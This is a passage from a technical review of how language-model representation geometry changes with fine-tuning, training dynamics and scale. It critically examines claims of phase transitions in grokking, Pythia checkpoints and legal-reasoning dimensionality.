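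Post-training can change the rank of a model's representations without changing the rank of its weights much. *GRRR* (2026) examined 29 changes between model versions and found that both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning left the singular values of weight matrices almost unchanged. In one sequence of models, the stable rank was 0.60 below its pretrained value both after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. Stable ranks before post-training were typically 109 to 184.

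A small example shows how the two findings fit together. Suppose the incoming vectors have variances of 1 and 100 along two directions, and a matrix stretches one of these directions by a factor of 10 and leaves the other unchanged. If it stretches the direction with the smaller variance, both outgoing variances are 100 and the participation ratio is 2. If it stretches the other, the variances are 1 and 10,000 and the participation ratio is almost 1. The matrix has the same singular values in both cases, and only its alignment with the data differs.

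Supervised fine-tuning usually seems to change representations more than reinforcement learning does. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning moved structures associated with particular behaviours farther from the pretrained model. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reported that it also created many features specific to the fine-tuned model, while reinforcement learning created fewer and milder ones. Neither result shows whether rank rises or falls, because representations can move far without gaining or losing dimensions.

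### Examples in the prompt or changes to the weights

A user can also adapt a model without training it by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. Doimo and colleagues compared this few-shot prompting with supervised fine-tuning on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They fine-tuned each model until it was about as accurate as the original model with five examples in the prompt, so that differences between the methods would not be due to differences in accuracy.

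Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B raised the peak intrinsic dimension of its last-token vectors from about 14 to 21, whereas putting five examples in the prompt raised it only to 16.5. The peak occurred around layer 16 in all cases.

The clearest difference was in how the vectors grouped. Doimo and colleagues located dense groups of points and compared them with the questions' subjects, using a score that is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. In the early layers of Llama-3-8B, including five examples in the prompt raised this score from below 0.27 to 0.82. Some of this rise may be because MMLU supplies only five examples per subject, so prompts on the same subject could share most of their text.

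Fine-tuning had its main effect in the later layers. In the second half of Llama-3-8B, the fine-tuned model's vectors formed a few large groups according to the answer letter, with a score of about 0.25, compared with less than 0.05 under few-shot prompting. Doimo and colleagues also measured the proportion of each question's nearest neighbours that stayed the same after fine-tuning. It fell from about 0.5 to 0.3 between layers 13 and 17, which confirms that the later layers had changed more.

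The difference between few-shot prompting and fine-tuning also seems to depend on model size or accuracy. In Llama-3-70B, the groups by answer were almost as clear with few-shot prompting (scores of 0.35 to 0.40) as with fine-tuning (about 0.45), so the sharp contrast in the smaller model does not hold generally.

### Fine-tuning that damages earlier knowledge

Before Barbero and colleagues applied the term "representational collapse" to long texts, Aghajanyan and colleagues (2020) used it in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* for the loss of generally useful representations when a pretrained model adapts to one task. They tested for it by freezing a fine-tuned model and checking how well its representations served other tasks. To reduce it, they penalised large changes in the model's predictions when they added small amounts of noise to the input. Collapse in this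 sense need not involve a lower dimension. A later paper by Aghajanyan and colleagues on "intrinsic dimensionality" studies a different quantity, the smallest number of independent directions of change in the parameters that is enough for fine-tuning.

A drop in rank does sometimes accompany worse performance. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* also describes a pretrained language model fine-tuned on time series. On text, the model's effective rank, averaged over 28 layers, fell from about 165 to 25, and its predictions became worse. On time series, the average fell only moderately, and rank rose in the middle layers. Measuring the model only on time series would have missed most of the damage to its handling of text.

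Less drastic fine-tuning can also lower dimensionality without any sign of damage. In *Less is More*, the mean local intrinsic dimension on the fine-tuning data fell in all layers, most clearly in the intermediate and last ones. The dimension on the training data also fell during grokking, in which a small model suddenly begins to solve unseen examples long after it has learned its training examples.

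| Study | Training | Data for the measurement | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | Web text | Effective rank | Rise |
| Doimo and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning on exam questions | Unseen exam questions | Peak intrinsic dimension | Rise from 14 to 21 |
| *Less is More* | Fine-tuning | The fine-tuning dataset | Mean local intrinsic dimension | Fall |
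| *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* | Fine-tuning on time series | Text | Effective rank | Fall from about 165 to 25 |

The studies in the table differ in model, task, data and measure, so comparing them doesn't show which difference reverses the result. Doimo and colleagues compared the last tokens of different questions, while *Less is More* estimated the dimension among the close neighbours of individual tokens. Fine-tuning could both spread questions apart and simplify the variation among each token's neighbours. Applying both measures to both sets of representations, in the same model before and after fine-tuning, would settle whether the two findings conflict.

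## Are the abrupt changes during training phase transitions?

Some properties of language models change abruptly during training, but the evidence so far doesn't establish that any of these changes is a phase transition in the strict sense. In particular, it doesn't show that the changes become sharper in larger networks. The clearest switch between two phases is in a toy model, and it occurs when the data change rather than as training proceeds. The most detailed claim about a real language model, Pythia-1.4B, rests on the difference between two neighbouring checkpoints from a single training run.

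### How to test a claimed transition

Researchers can compute hundreds of quantities from a network, and some of them will jump by chance or because of how they are defined. A jump is more convincing if the researchers chose the quantity, and any threshold on it, before they looked at the training run.

They also need checkpoints inside the change. Suppose a quantity is 3 per cent at step 256 and 97 per cent at step 512. It may have jumped, but the smooth curve

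f(t) = 1 / (1 + (360/t)¹⁰)

passes through the same two values. The change should also look narrow on both a linear and a logarithmic time axis, and other measures of the same property should change at the same step.

Repeating the training with new random seeds shows whether an abrupt change recurs. The individual runs matter more than their average, because averaging ten runs that each jump at a different step produces a gradual curve.

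The strict definition also requires the change to become sharper as the system gets larger, as in the earlier example of locked magnets. To test this for a network, one would train several sizes and check whether the change narrows in a similarly regular way.

Finally, researchers have to rule out the learning-rate schedule as the cause. During a linear warm-up, the learning rate at step t is proportional to t, so the sum of the learning rates up to step t grows as t². This sum quadruples between steps 256 and 512. A change in that interval could occur because the parameters have moved far enough by then, and retraining with a longer or shorter warm-up would show whether the change moves to a different step.

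These tests apply to changes during training. Some papers report phase transitions as the sampling temperature varies, but those are changes in the text that a trained model generates.

### A toy model with a real switch

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if several features share a direction, an arrangement known as superposition. In 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition* with a small network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it:

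x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The vector x holds the values of n features, W compresses them into fewer than n numbers, and ReLU replaces negative outputs with zero. Each feature is either zero or a random value between 0 and 1, and in sparse data it is usually zero.

The smallest case has two features and one hidden number, and a short calculation shows how the best solution switches. Let p be the probability that a feature is active. The network can reserve the hidden number for the first feature, with W = (1, 0), and always guess the mean p/2 for the second. Its expected squared error is then the variance of the second feature:

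error(reserve) = p/3 − p²/4

Alternatively, it can use W = (1, −1), so that positive hidden values stand for the first feature and negative ones for the second. This works perfectly unless both features are active. Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6, so

error(share) = 2 · p² · 1/6 = p²/3

The two errors are equal at p = 4/7, with sharing better for sparser data and reserving better for denser data. The lowest achievable error is continuous at this point, but its slope falls abruptly from 0.38 to 0.05, and the best weight for the second feature jumps from −1 to 0. The switch between these two solutions has the form of a first-order transition, though adjusting the weights and biases more finely could move the crossing point.

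The change is perfectly sharp with only two features because the calculation always picks the solution with the lowest error. This corresponds to zero temperature in the formula for the locked magnets, tanh(N·b/T), where the alignment is a step function of b for any N. So the test of whether the change gets sharper with size doesn't apply.

The control parameter here is the sparsity of the data, so the calculation doesn't show what happens at successive training steps. A network that reaches the worse solution by gradient descent may also stay there. Geometric measurements can fail to detect this kind of switch. Here the hidden vector is a single number on both sides of the switch, so its effective rank and participation ratio are 1 throughout.

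### Grokking and spectral entropy

In grokking, as mentioned earlier, a small network solves unseen examples only long after it has learned its training examples. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, attribute it to a loss of dimensionality. They trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 97, using 20 per cent of all pairs, and tracked the normalised spectral entropy of the vectors that enter the output layer:

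H = S / ln d

Here S is the entropy of the variance shares and d = 128 is the width, so the effective rank is 128 to the power H.

Training accuracy reached 100 per cent within about 500 steps, but accuracy on unseen pairs took 14,360 steps on average to reach 99 per cent. By then H had fallen from about 0.78 to 0.61, which means the effective rank had fallen from about 44 to 19. H fell over most of the training and continued to fall slowly afterwards, so accuracy changed much more abruptly than the geometry.

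Truong and colleagues report that every run crosses a proposed critical threshold of H = 0.609 before grokking. They obtained this threshold by averaging the entropy H at the moment of grokking over ten runs, where it ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. However, a run that grokked at 0.654 had not yet reached 0.609, unless its entropy had dipped and risen again. They measured the reported average lead of 1,020 steps before grokking with a different criterion, a drop of more than 0.05 over five evaluations spaced 200 steps apart. That rate is about four times the average rate of decline, so the entropy does seem to fall faster shortly before grokking.

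They also fitted a power law to the time remaining until grokking:

time remaining = 245,000 · (H − 0.609)^1.65

The formula predicts about 5,500 remaining steps at a distance of 0.1 from the threshold and about 1,700 at 0.05. The approach therefore speeds up, with the first half of the distance taking more than twice as long as the second. Truong and colleagues compare this to critical slowing down, but in critical slowing down a system responds more and more slowly as it nears a transition. The fit explains about half of the variation in remaining time, and a forecast for one run has a 95 per cent range of about 6,000 steps either way.

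To test for causation, they interfered with the representations during training. They mixed each vector z with another from the same batch,

z̃ = 0.9·z + 0.1·z(other)

and trained the network on both the original and the mixed vectors. This delayed grokking by 5,020 steps on average (p = 0.044). Since the size of the weights is a rival explanation for grokking, a further experiment kept the mixing but rescaled the weights to follow their usual growth. In this norm-matched control, 28 of 30 runs grokked within 50,000 steps, on average 8,304 steps later than normal (p = 0.00005).

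The control makes it unlikely that a change in weight size caused the delay, but it doesn't establish that entropy did. If the second vector is drawn independently, mixing multiplies the variance in every direction by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which leaves the normalised entropy of the cloud unchanged. Mixing can therefore affect entropy only through what the network learns. It also changes the task, because the network has to produce the right answer from a mixed vector. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that altered gradients could contribute to the delay, and they call their evidence interventional rather than fully causal.

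A counterexample from the same paper is more decisive. A multilayer perceptron, a network without attention, memorised a smaller version of the task, and its entropy H fell from 0.76 to 0.15. Yet its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for 80,000 steps, while a transformer grokked after about 1,600. Low entropy therefore doesn't show whether a network has generalised or only memorised.

The content of the leading directions did differ. In the transformers that grokked, the vectors' positions along the principal directions came to vary like sine and cosine waves of the sum, which are useful for modular addition. An alignment score for this pattern rose from about 0.12 to 0.62 as entropy fell. In the perceptron it never exceeded about 0.05. The alignment also rose gradually rather than in a jump.

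The learning-rate schedule is an unlikely trigger for grokking. Truong and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.001 and no schedule, and in five runs the grokking step ranged from 9,200 to 26,500. But they used only one width and depth, so they couldn't test whether the change sharpens as the network grows. The best support for a strict transition comes from theory. Hong and Hong report that Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel derived a first-order transition in a simplified two-layer network, with one stable state for memorising and another for generalising, and found hysteresis and mixed phases.

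Falling dimensionality isn't a general precursor of sudden learning. Song and colleagues cite work by Gopalani and Hu on small transformers whose loss stays on a long plateau before it drops. The hidden states of different tokens are nearly parallel during the plateau, so collapse accompanies the failure to learn. Truong and colleagues' transformers show the opposite pattern, with effective rank falling when learning succeeds.

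### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely. If a text mentions "Mrs Dalloway" and later contains "Mrs", the head raises the probability of "Dalloway". In a standard transformer this takes two layers. A head in an earlier layer passes information about each token to the token after it, and the induction head uses that information to find the match.

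In 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads formed in their models between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text, as measured by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Because this measure is a difference in loss, all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the change.

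The change appeared in models of very different sizes, but not in models with only one layer. When the researchers altered the attention keys so that a single layer could form induction heads, the change appeared in one-layer models too. This is good evidence that induction heads are involved, and it suggests that the learning-rate schedule is unlikely to be the only cause. It is weaker evidence for a phase transition, because the change is spread over a doubling of the number of training tokens, and its appearance at many sizes doesn't show that it sharpens with size.

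Another approach looks for stages in the loss itself. Starting from a solution, one measures the volume V of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε higher. For small ε, and ignoring a possible logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. With two parameters and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the parameter settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, they form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is ½. A low value means many changes to the parameters barely affect the loss.

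In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of a small two-layer language model. They placed stage boundaries where the curve levelled off, and induction heads formed within one of the stages. This method doesn't require choosing a behaviour in advance, but it can place boundaries only once the whole curve is available. A smooth curve can also level off, so the stages can be real even if the changes between them aren't abrupt.

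### Whole words in a small transformer

Hong and Hong trained an eight-layer, character-level transformer on the works of Shakespeare, using five random seeds. They generated text at successive checkpoints and counted a word as correct if it occurs in the training text. Several statistics changed together around steps 230 to 250. The average length of correct words began to rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked near step 250 and then collapsed. The change is narrow whether training steps are plotted on a linear or a logarithmic axis.

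Hong and Hong's main order parameter is the index of dispersion D, the variance of a count divided by its mean. For rare, independent events, D is close to 1. They counted correct and incorrect words in windows of 21 words. During training, D for correct words fell from near 1 to below 1, and D for incorrect words did the reverse. They interpret this swap as a reorganisation from random to regular word use.

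A simpler explanation is that correct words became more common. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the number of correct words in a window has mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p). This gives

D(correct) = 1 − p and D(incorrect) = p

As p rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1, the two values swap even though no new regularity appears. Hong and Hong's second statistic, the distance of the counts from a Poisson distribution, changes in the same direction for the same reason. The agreement between these measures is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears. However, the rise in p alone doesn't explain the brief peak in incorrect words.

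How the text was generated may also have sharpened the change. The listed default is greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable character, so the output switches as soon as one character's probability overtakes another's, even if both probabilities change slowly. Measuring the probabilities directly would avoid this. Hong and Hong did not examine hidden states, so the study doesn't show whether the internal geometry changed at the same time.

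### A phase diagram of hidden states

Song and colleagues did measure internal geometry. They represent each document at each layer as a point with two coordinates. Let μ be the mean of the document's token vectors, μ(ref) the mean over the tokens of the other 95 documents, δ = μ − μ(ref), and C the covariance matrix of the document's own tokens. The first coordinate, "document distinguishability", compares the document's distance from the others with the spread of its own tokens:

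u = ‖δ‖² / √(tr C²)

The second, "document dimension" or d_C, is the participation ratio of C. Neither changes if one rotates or rescales the vectors. Together they also give the approximate average cosine between two tokens of the same document, measured from μ(ref):

E = u / (√d_C + u)

Trained models typically settle near u = 1.08 and d_C = 117, a point that Song and colleagues call P*. E is about 0.09 at P*, so a document's tokens share a direction, but the differences between them are much larger than what they share. If u grows without limit, the distances between tokens in the same document shrink toward zero relative to the distances between documents.

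The eight trained models come from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Mistral, Falcon3 and Granite families. All of them entered a small central region of the diagram, typically within the first 11 per cent of their depth, and stayed there. Their typical positions in the deeper half differed by a factor of only about 1.2, even though the models differ in width, depth and training data.

For comparison, Song and colleagues made 156 untrained networks by replacing the weights inside the layers with random numbers of various sizes, while keeping the trained token embeddings. Small random weights mostly led to a "collapse region" with high u and low d_C, and large ones to a "noise region" with low u and high d_C. Most of the deep-layer points fell in the collapse region for 58 networks, in the noise region for 90 and in the central region for eight.

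The boundaries come from the same data. A position belongs to the "working phase" if trained models account for more than half of the weighted points around it, and otherwise to the "drifting phase". This definition makes it unsurprising that trained models lie in the working phase, although they could have been scattered across the diagram.

Song and colleagues expect the overlap between the two regions to shrink in deeper networks, but very slowly. The steps of untrained networks get shorter roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the layer number. Song and colleagues extrapolate that doubling the depth would move a network by only another factor of 1.5 on the diagram. At that rate, moving it by a factor of ten would take about 60 times the depth.

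### Motion from layer to layer

Position alone can't separate the two phases, because some untrained networks pass through the central region on their way elsewhere. Song and colleagues therefore also describe how a document moves. Let x(t) be its position at layer t, using the logarithms of u and d_C, and let v(t) = x(t) − x(t−1) be its latest step. They model the next step with a discrete Langevin equation, a type that physicists use for particles subject to both steady and random forces:

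v(t+1) = α·v(t) + F(x(t)) + η(t)

The inertia coefficient α measures how much of the last step carries over. The effective force F depends only on the current position, and η is random variation. Near P*, they approximate the force by a straight-line formula:

F(x) ≈ a + J(x − P*)

The eigenvalues λ of the matrix J determine whether nearby paths converge. If α is zero, each layer multiplies a small difference between two paths by 1 + λ. In general, the multiplier m solves

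m² − (1 + λ + α)m + α = 0

The contraction rate is −ln of the largest multiplier in absolute value. It is positive if differences shrink along every direction.

In the untrained networks, α was 0.29 and the contraction rate was −0.022. Differences shrank along one direction and grew along another. In the trained models, α was about 0, the rate was 0.011 and differences shrank along both directions. The effects are small. Over 40 layers, these rates would enlarge a difference about 2.4-fold in the untrained networks and reduce it by about a third in the trained ones. The rate for trained models is also uncertain, with a range of 0.005 to 0.030 that covers only the middle 68 per cent of resampled estimates.

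The appendices contain many robustness tests of this comparison. Song and colleagues changed the reference point, the range of the fit and the grid they used to estimate the force. They also left out each architecture in turn and repeated the analysis with half of the documents. The contraction rate stayed negative for untrained networks and positive for trained ones in every test. In separate fits, it was positive for each of the eight trained models. These tests support the contrast between the two groups well, but none of them measures how abruptly a network passes from one phase to the other.

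### The jump in Pythia-1.4B

To address that question, Song and colleagues followed Pythia-1.4B through training, using 19 of its 154 checkpoints. It was not one of the eight trained models, so they fixed the boundary of the working phase without it. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of deep-layer states in the working phase rose from almost none to a large majority, and the inertia coefficient fell from roughly 0.5 to about 0.

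They relate the two changes through the lever rule, which physicists use for mixtures of two phases. If φ is the share of states in the working phase,

α = φ·α(working) + (1 − φ)·α(drifting)

The fit gives −0.035 for the working phase and 0.538 for the drifting phase, and it reproduces the drop, but this is a weak test of coexistence. φ is near zero at the early checkpoints and high at the later ones, so two adjustable values can reproduce almost any drop that happens as φ rises. Checkpoints with intermediate φ would provide a real test, but none exists between the two steps.

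The contraction rate changed gradually. It was about zero in the drifting phase and mostly positive afterwards, however Song and colleagues grouped the checkpoints. They use the sign of this rate to distinguish the two phases, so its gradual change weakens the case for a phase transition, even though a phase transition doesn't require every quantity to jump.

The untrained model is also an awkward case, because 89 per cent of its deep-layer states already lay in the working phase at step 0. Song and colleagues nevertheless assign this checkpoint to the drifting phase, because its inertia is high and its states still move steadily in one direction from layer to layer. They also leave it out of the lever-rule fit. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that φ alone can't serve as an order parameter. During training, φ starts high, falls almost to zero by step 64 and rises again after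 step 256.

The final Pythia model also lies some distance from the others, at u = 0.63 and d_C = 27. Its context is limited to 2,048 tokens, while the other models process up to 16,384. By the 1/P rule, having only 2,000 independent samples would lower a participation ratio of 117 to about 111. But neighbouring tokens aren't independent and a short extract covers less material, so text length could explain more of the gap than this small drop. Running all eight models on equally short extracts would show how much it explains.

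The table compares the three claims on the tests set out above.

| Test | Truong and colleagues, grokking | Hong and Hong, whole words | Song and colleagues, Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order parameter fixed in advance | Threshold taken from the moment of grokking | Not stated | Boundary set by other models, with an exception for step 0 |
| Checkpoints within the change | Every 200 steps | Spacing not stated | None |
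| Agreement of other measures | Fourier alignment changes gradually | Measures share the same word counts | Inertia jumps, contraction rate does not |
| Repetition over seeds | 10 in the main experiment | 5 | 1 run |
| Sharpening with size | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Learning-rate schedule excluded | Probably | Schedule not stated | No |

### Other events on Pythia's training axis

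Comparing Pythia's transitions with other findings requires converting steps to tokens. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) gives Pythia's batch size as 1,024 sequences. Each sequence has 2,048 tokens, so one step processes about 2.1 million tokens.

| Event | Training steps | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into the working phase, Pythia-1.4B | 256 to 512 | 0.5 to 1.1 billion |
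| Sharp fall in intrinsic dimension, three Pythia models | Before about 1,000 | Before about 2.1 billion |
| Induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' models, converted to Pythia steps | About 1,200 to 2,400 | 2.5 to 5 billion |

The first two events may overlap, but one concerns the representations of tokens within a document and the other concerns those of the last tokens of different sentences. Song and colleagues compare their jump to the formation of induction heads. If Pythia forms these heads after about as many tokens as Olsson and colleagues' models did, the jump comes hundreds of steps earlier and is a separate event. But token count is only a rough guide to when the heads form, because batch size and learning rate also affect how fast a model learns.

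All three events happen early enough that learning-rate warm-up could affect them. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* confirms that every Pythia model trained with a warm-up, and Li and colleagues found that the first geometric collapse, at the start of their three pretraining stages, coincides with the rising learning rate. A warm-up of 1 per cent of the run, a common setting, would last 1,430 steps and cover the interval from step 256 to step 512. The learning rate summed up to step 256 would then equal only 23 steps at the full rate, and the sum up to step 512 would equal 92. Song and colleagues' tests don't separate the effect of this increase from a transition in the network itself.

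The public checkpoints allow some further tests. *Pythia* (2023) describes a rerun of the whole suite that added checkpoints at step 0 and at every power of two up to 512. The checkpoints from step 1 to step 32, which Song and colleagues skipped, could show how the initial 89 per cent disappears. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used a 14-million-parameter Pythia model with ten seeds, and these runs could show whether the later jump recurs.

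However, none of these runs has a checkpoint between steps 256 and 512, so they can't show how abrupt the jump is. Measuring that requires new training runs, but they can be short, since the first 1,000 steps are 0.7 per cent of Pythia's full run. Saving a checkpoint every few steps, at several model sizes and with several warm-up lengths, would show whether the jump is sharper in larger models and whether its timing depends on the warm-up length.

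## Does making a model larger change its geometry abruptly?

Most geometric properties that researchers have compared across model sizes change gradually or hardly at all. There are two possible exceptions. In the Pythia family, the final layers of small models degenerate late in training, while those of larger models don't. In Llama models, the representations of legal prompts seem to occupy fewer dimensions at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion. Neither comparison covers enough sizes, model families and training runs to establish an abrupt change.

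### Jumps in behaviour

The question grew out of a dispute over whether abilities "emerge" abruptly as models get larger. Wei and colleagues described such jumps in 2022, and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of them come from all-or-nothing scoring.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers chance differences between training runs as another explanation. It examines models trained on addition with different random seeds and tested on longer inputs than those in training. At many model sizes, scores split into a high group and a low group. Across sizes, scores changed smoothly for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others.

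Suppose every run scores either 10 or 90 per cent, and the share of high-scoring runs rises steadily from a tenth at the smallest model size to nine-tenths at the largest. The average score then rises steadily from 18 to 82 per cent. But a researcher with only one run per size would see a jump from 10 to 90 per cent wherever a low-scoring run happened to be followed by a high-scoring one at the next size.

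These explanations can both be true, since scoring can exaggerate a jump that occurs only with some random seeds. The dispute was still open in early 2026, when *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) described it as a debate over whether the transitions are genuine or depend on the metric. Geometric measures avoid the scoring problem, but most model families have only one public training run per size, so researchers usually can't check whether a jump depends on the seed.

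### Linear and intrinsic dimension

Lee and colleagues measured seven Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and widths from 128 to 5,120 coordinates. As in their training experiments, they computed the intrinsic dimension and the number of principal components needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance. They did this for eight versions of their artificial sentences and for ordinary text, and averaged each measure over the layers.

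The number of components grew in proportion to the width, and a straight line fitted the counts with a correlation above 0.99 in all eight versions. The intrinsic dimension stayed on the order of ten and showed no significant trend. Lee and colleagues suggest that once models are good enough, they recover the number of independent choices behind their input, and this number doesn't depend on model size.

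The 99 per cent threshold may explain the proportional growth more simply. If the variances decline with the same slope at every width, the number of components needed to reach that threshold grows almost in proportion to the width. With α = 1, the number is about 928 for 1,000 directions and about 3,660 for 4,000.

The high correlation is good evidence against a large jump among the widest models, but there could still be one among the small models. If the count were the same share of the width in six of the models and half that share in the one with 768 coordinates, the correlation would still be 0.997.

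Other properties also vary little with size. Li and colleagues found their pretraining stages in models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Lombardo and colleagues found their three depth stages at every size from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Within each model family, a linear fit on network depth explains at least 99 per cent of the variation in where the last stage starts. However, they attribute the middle-stage dip in Qwen2.5-1.5B's effective rank, about 80 dimensions, to the model's limited capacity.

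*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures how closely the distances between a prompt's tokens resemble distances along the branches of a tree. Model size alone predicted the resemblance poorly. In a series of models specialised for mathematics, the distances in the 7-billion-parameter model were less tree-like in every domain, with the largest difference on programming problems. Most of the differences between sizes appeared in the first few layers and near the output.

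### The final layers of small models

Averages over all layers can hide a change confined to the last one. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, found such a change in the Pythia models, which were trained on 300 billion tokens. In models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss rose again late in training, an effect they call saturation. Pythia-160M's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 79.6 per cent at the best checkpoint to 73.4 per cent at the last.

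In the final layer, the average cosine between vectors was either close to zero or very high. Among the Pythia models, only those with 160 million parameters or fewer had high values, and their cosines rose abruptly at about the time the loss began to rise. The singular values of the output (unembedding) matrix also became more and more equal and then abruptly very unequal, with a few much larger than the rest.

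The abrupt change here happens during training. Across model sizes, there seems to be a threshold between widths of 768 and 1,024 coordinates, but the 410-million-parameter model only partly fits it. That model has 1,024 coordinates, and its final-layer cosines didn't become high, yet it also got worse late in training.

Godey and colleagues explain the threshold by the softmax bottleneck, which Yang and colleagues described in 2018. The scores for all contexts form a matrix

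L = HWᵀ

where H has one final vector of d numbers per context and W has one row of d numbers per vocabulary entry. The rank of L can't exceed d. If the true log-probabilities need more dimensions than that, the model can't match all of them.

Godey and colleagues tested how many dimensions are enough by freezing several trained models and fitting new output matrices of limited rank. Predictions became noticeably worse below a rank of about 1,000, regardless of model size. They also counted which tokens followed each four-token context in several text collections and approximated the resulting probability table with fewer dimensions. Using 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halved the error, but making it negligible took 10,000 to 15,000. The text statistics therefore show no sharp cutoff near 1,000 dimensions.

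Godey and Artzi (2026) argue in *Lost in Backpropagation* that the limit on what a model can express is weaker than it seems. They prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely next token its correct probability, whatever the size of the vocabulary. This is possible because the output vectors of all V tokens can be spaced evenly around a circle. A final vector that points at one of them then gives that token the highest score, and lengthening the vector raises the token's probability from about 1/V towards 1.

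In their view, the bottleneck mainly harms learning. The gradient that reaches the final vectors is

∇_H = ∇_L W

so the network before the output matrix receives only the part of the score gradient ∇_L that lies in the d directions W can pass on. In five model families, the lost part was 95 to 99 per cent as long as the whole gradient. This is close to what chance would produce. A random selection of 4,096 directions out of 128,256, the width and vocabulary size of Llama 3 8B, would lose about 98 per cent. The loss shrank as models got wider.

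Godey and Artzi then trained eight models with the same six-layer network, 4,096 coordinates wide, and varied only the rank of the output matrix, from 32 to 4,096. Predictions improved with every doubling, with no threshold near 1,000. The full-rank model reached the rank-32 model's final loss with only about a sixteenth of the training. Even the last doubling, from 2,048 to 4,096, raised the average benchmark score by 0.55 points. The 2024 experiment fitted only the output matrix, to representations that were already trained, so it couldn't show how a low rank affects the training of the rest of the network.

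A second experiment is less convincing. Godey and Artzi trained models with 576 coordinates on sequences that each repeat a single symbol. The task became harder as the number of symbols grew from 1,024 to 131,072, until no learning rate they tried worked well. But the training text stayed at 41 million tokens, so each symbol occurred about 40,000 times in the easiest version and about 300 times in the hardest, which could also explain the difficulty.

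*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* provides the most direct test of whether small models must degenerate. It compares Pythia-14M with an OLMo model of the same size and configuration. The architectures differ only in that Pythia computes its attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel, while the OLMo model computes them in sequence. Late in training, Pythia-14M's loss rose and the effective rank of its output matrix dropped sharply. Neither happened in the OLMo model, so small size alone doesn't cause the degeneration. The paper suggests parallel attention as a possible contributor but doesn't test this separately.

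Another OLMo run, with less data and smaller batches, ended with a much lower effective rank but no rise in loss, so low rank is not sufficient for saturation. The comparison can't show that low rank is also unnecessary, as the paper concludes, because the only model that got worse also lost rank.

Pythia also provided most of the evidence for a threshold at a different width. In *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, Xu tested whether the distances between a layer's vectors depend especially on the directions the output matrix uses. This dependence weakened in the late layers during training in models with up to 1,024 coordinates, while the loss kept improving, but it persisted in models with 2,048 or more. No Pythia model has a width in between, so the comparison can't show how sharp the boundary is.

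Removing a few dominant directions restored the alignment in the small models, so those directions had hidden the predictive structure without destroying it. The high cosines that Godey and colleagues measured could have a similar cause, since one large shared direction is enough to produce them.

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026), a revised version of Xu's paper, no longer makes the claim about scale in its abstract or list of contributions. In this version, Xu altered final vectors along the 5 per cent of directions that the output matrix amplifies least. These changes moved the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average changed the predicted probabilities several times as much.

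This is possible because only the scores of plausible tokens have much effect on the prediction. If "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of one half, raising one score by ε and lowering the other by ε moves the scores by a squared distance of 2ε² and changes the prediction by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about ε²/2. Making the same change to the scores of two very improbable tokens moves the scores equally far but has almost no effect on the prediction. Xu found the pattern in all ten models, which ranged from 70 million to about 8 billion parameters, with no sign that it begins at a particular size.

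### From 501 to 274 dimensions in legal reasoning

Anderson makes the most explicit claim of a phase transition with model size. The study compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on legal, mathematical, scientific and programming tasks. Anderson recorded the final-layer vectors of the last prompt token and of every token the models generated as they worked towards an answer.

The main measure is the number of principal components that account for 95 per cent of the variance. Anderson computed it over the last prompt tokens of all tasks in a domain, so it describes the representations before the model has written any reasoning. The number fell from 501 to 274 for law, a drop Anderson calls "crystallization", but hardly changed for science and mathematics.

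The value 501 also appears for mathematics, at both sizes. Three identical results in eight conditions, from models with 4,096 and 8,192 coordinates, are unlikely to be a coincidence. More likely, the software computed only the first 500 components. Programs often find the count by adding up the components' shares of the variance and returning one more than the number of running totals below 95 per cent. If all 500 totals are below 95 per cent, the result is 501. The number of prompts can't be the limit, because there were 5,000 for law and 7,473 for mathematics.

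Anderson doesn't mention such a limit in the methods, and the code isn't public, but a second measure suggests one too. Anderson also counted the components of each answer's token vectors separately and took the median. The paper reports the ratio of the first count to this median, so dividing the first count by the ratio gives the median.

| Domain | Prompts | Components across prompts, 8B → 70B | Reported ratio, 8B → 70B | Implied median within answers, 8B → 70B |
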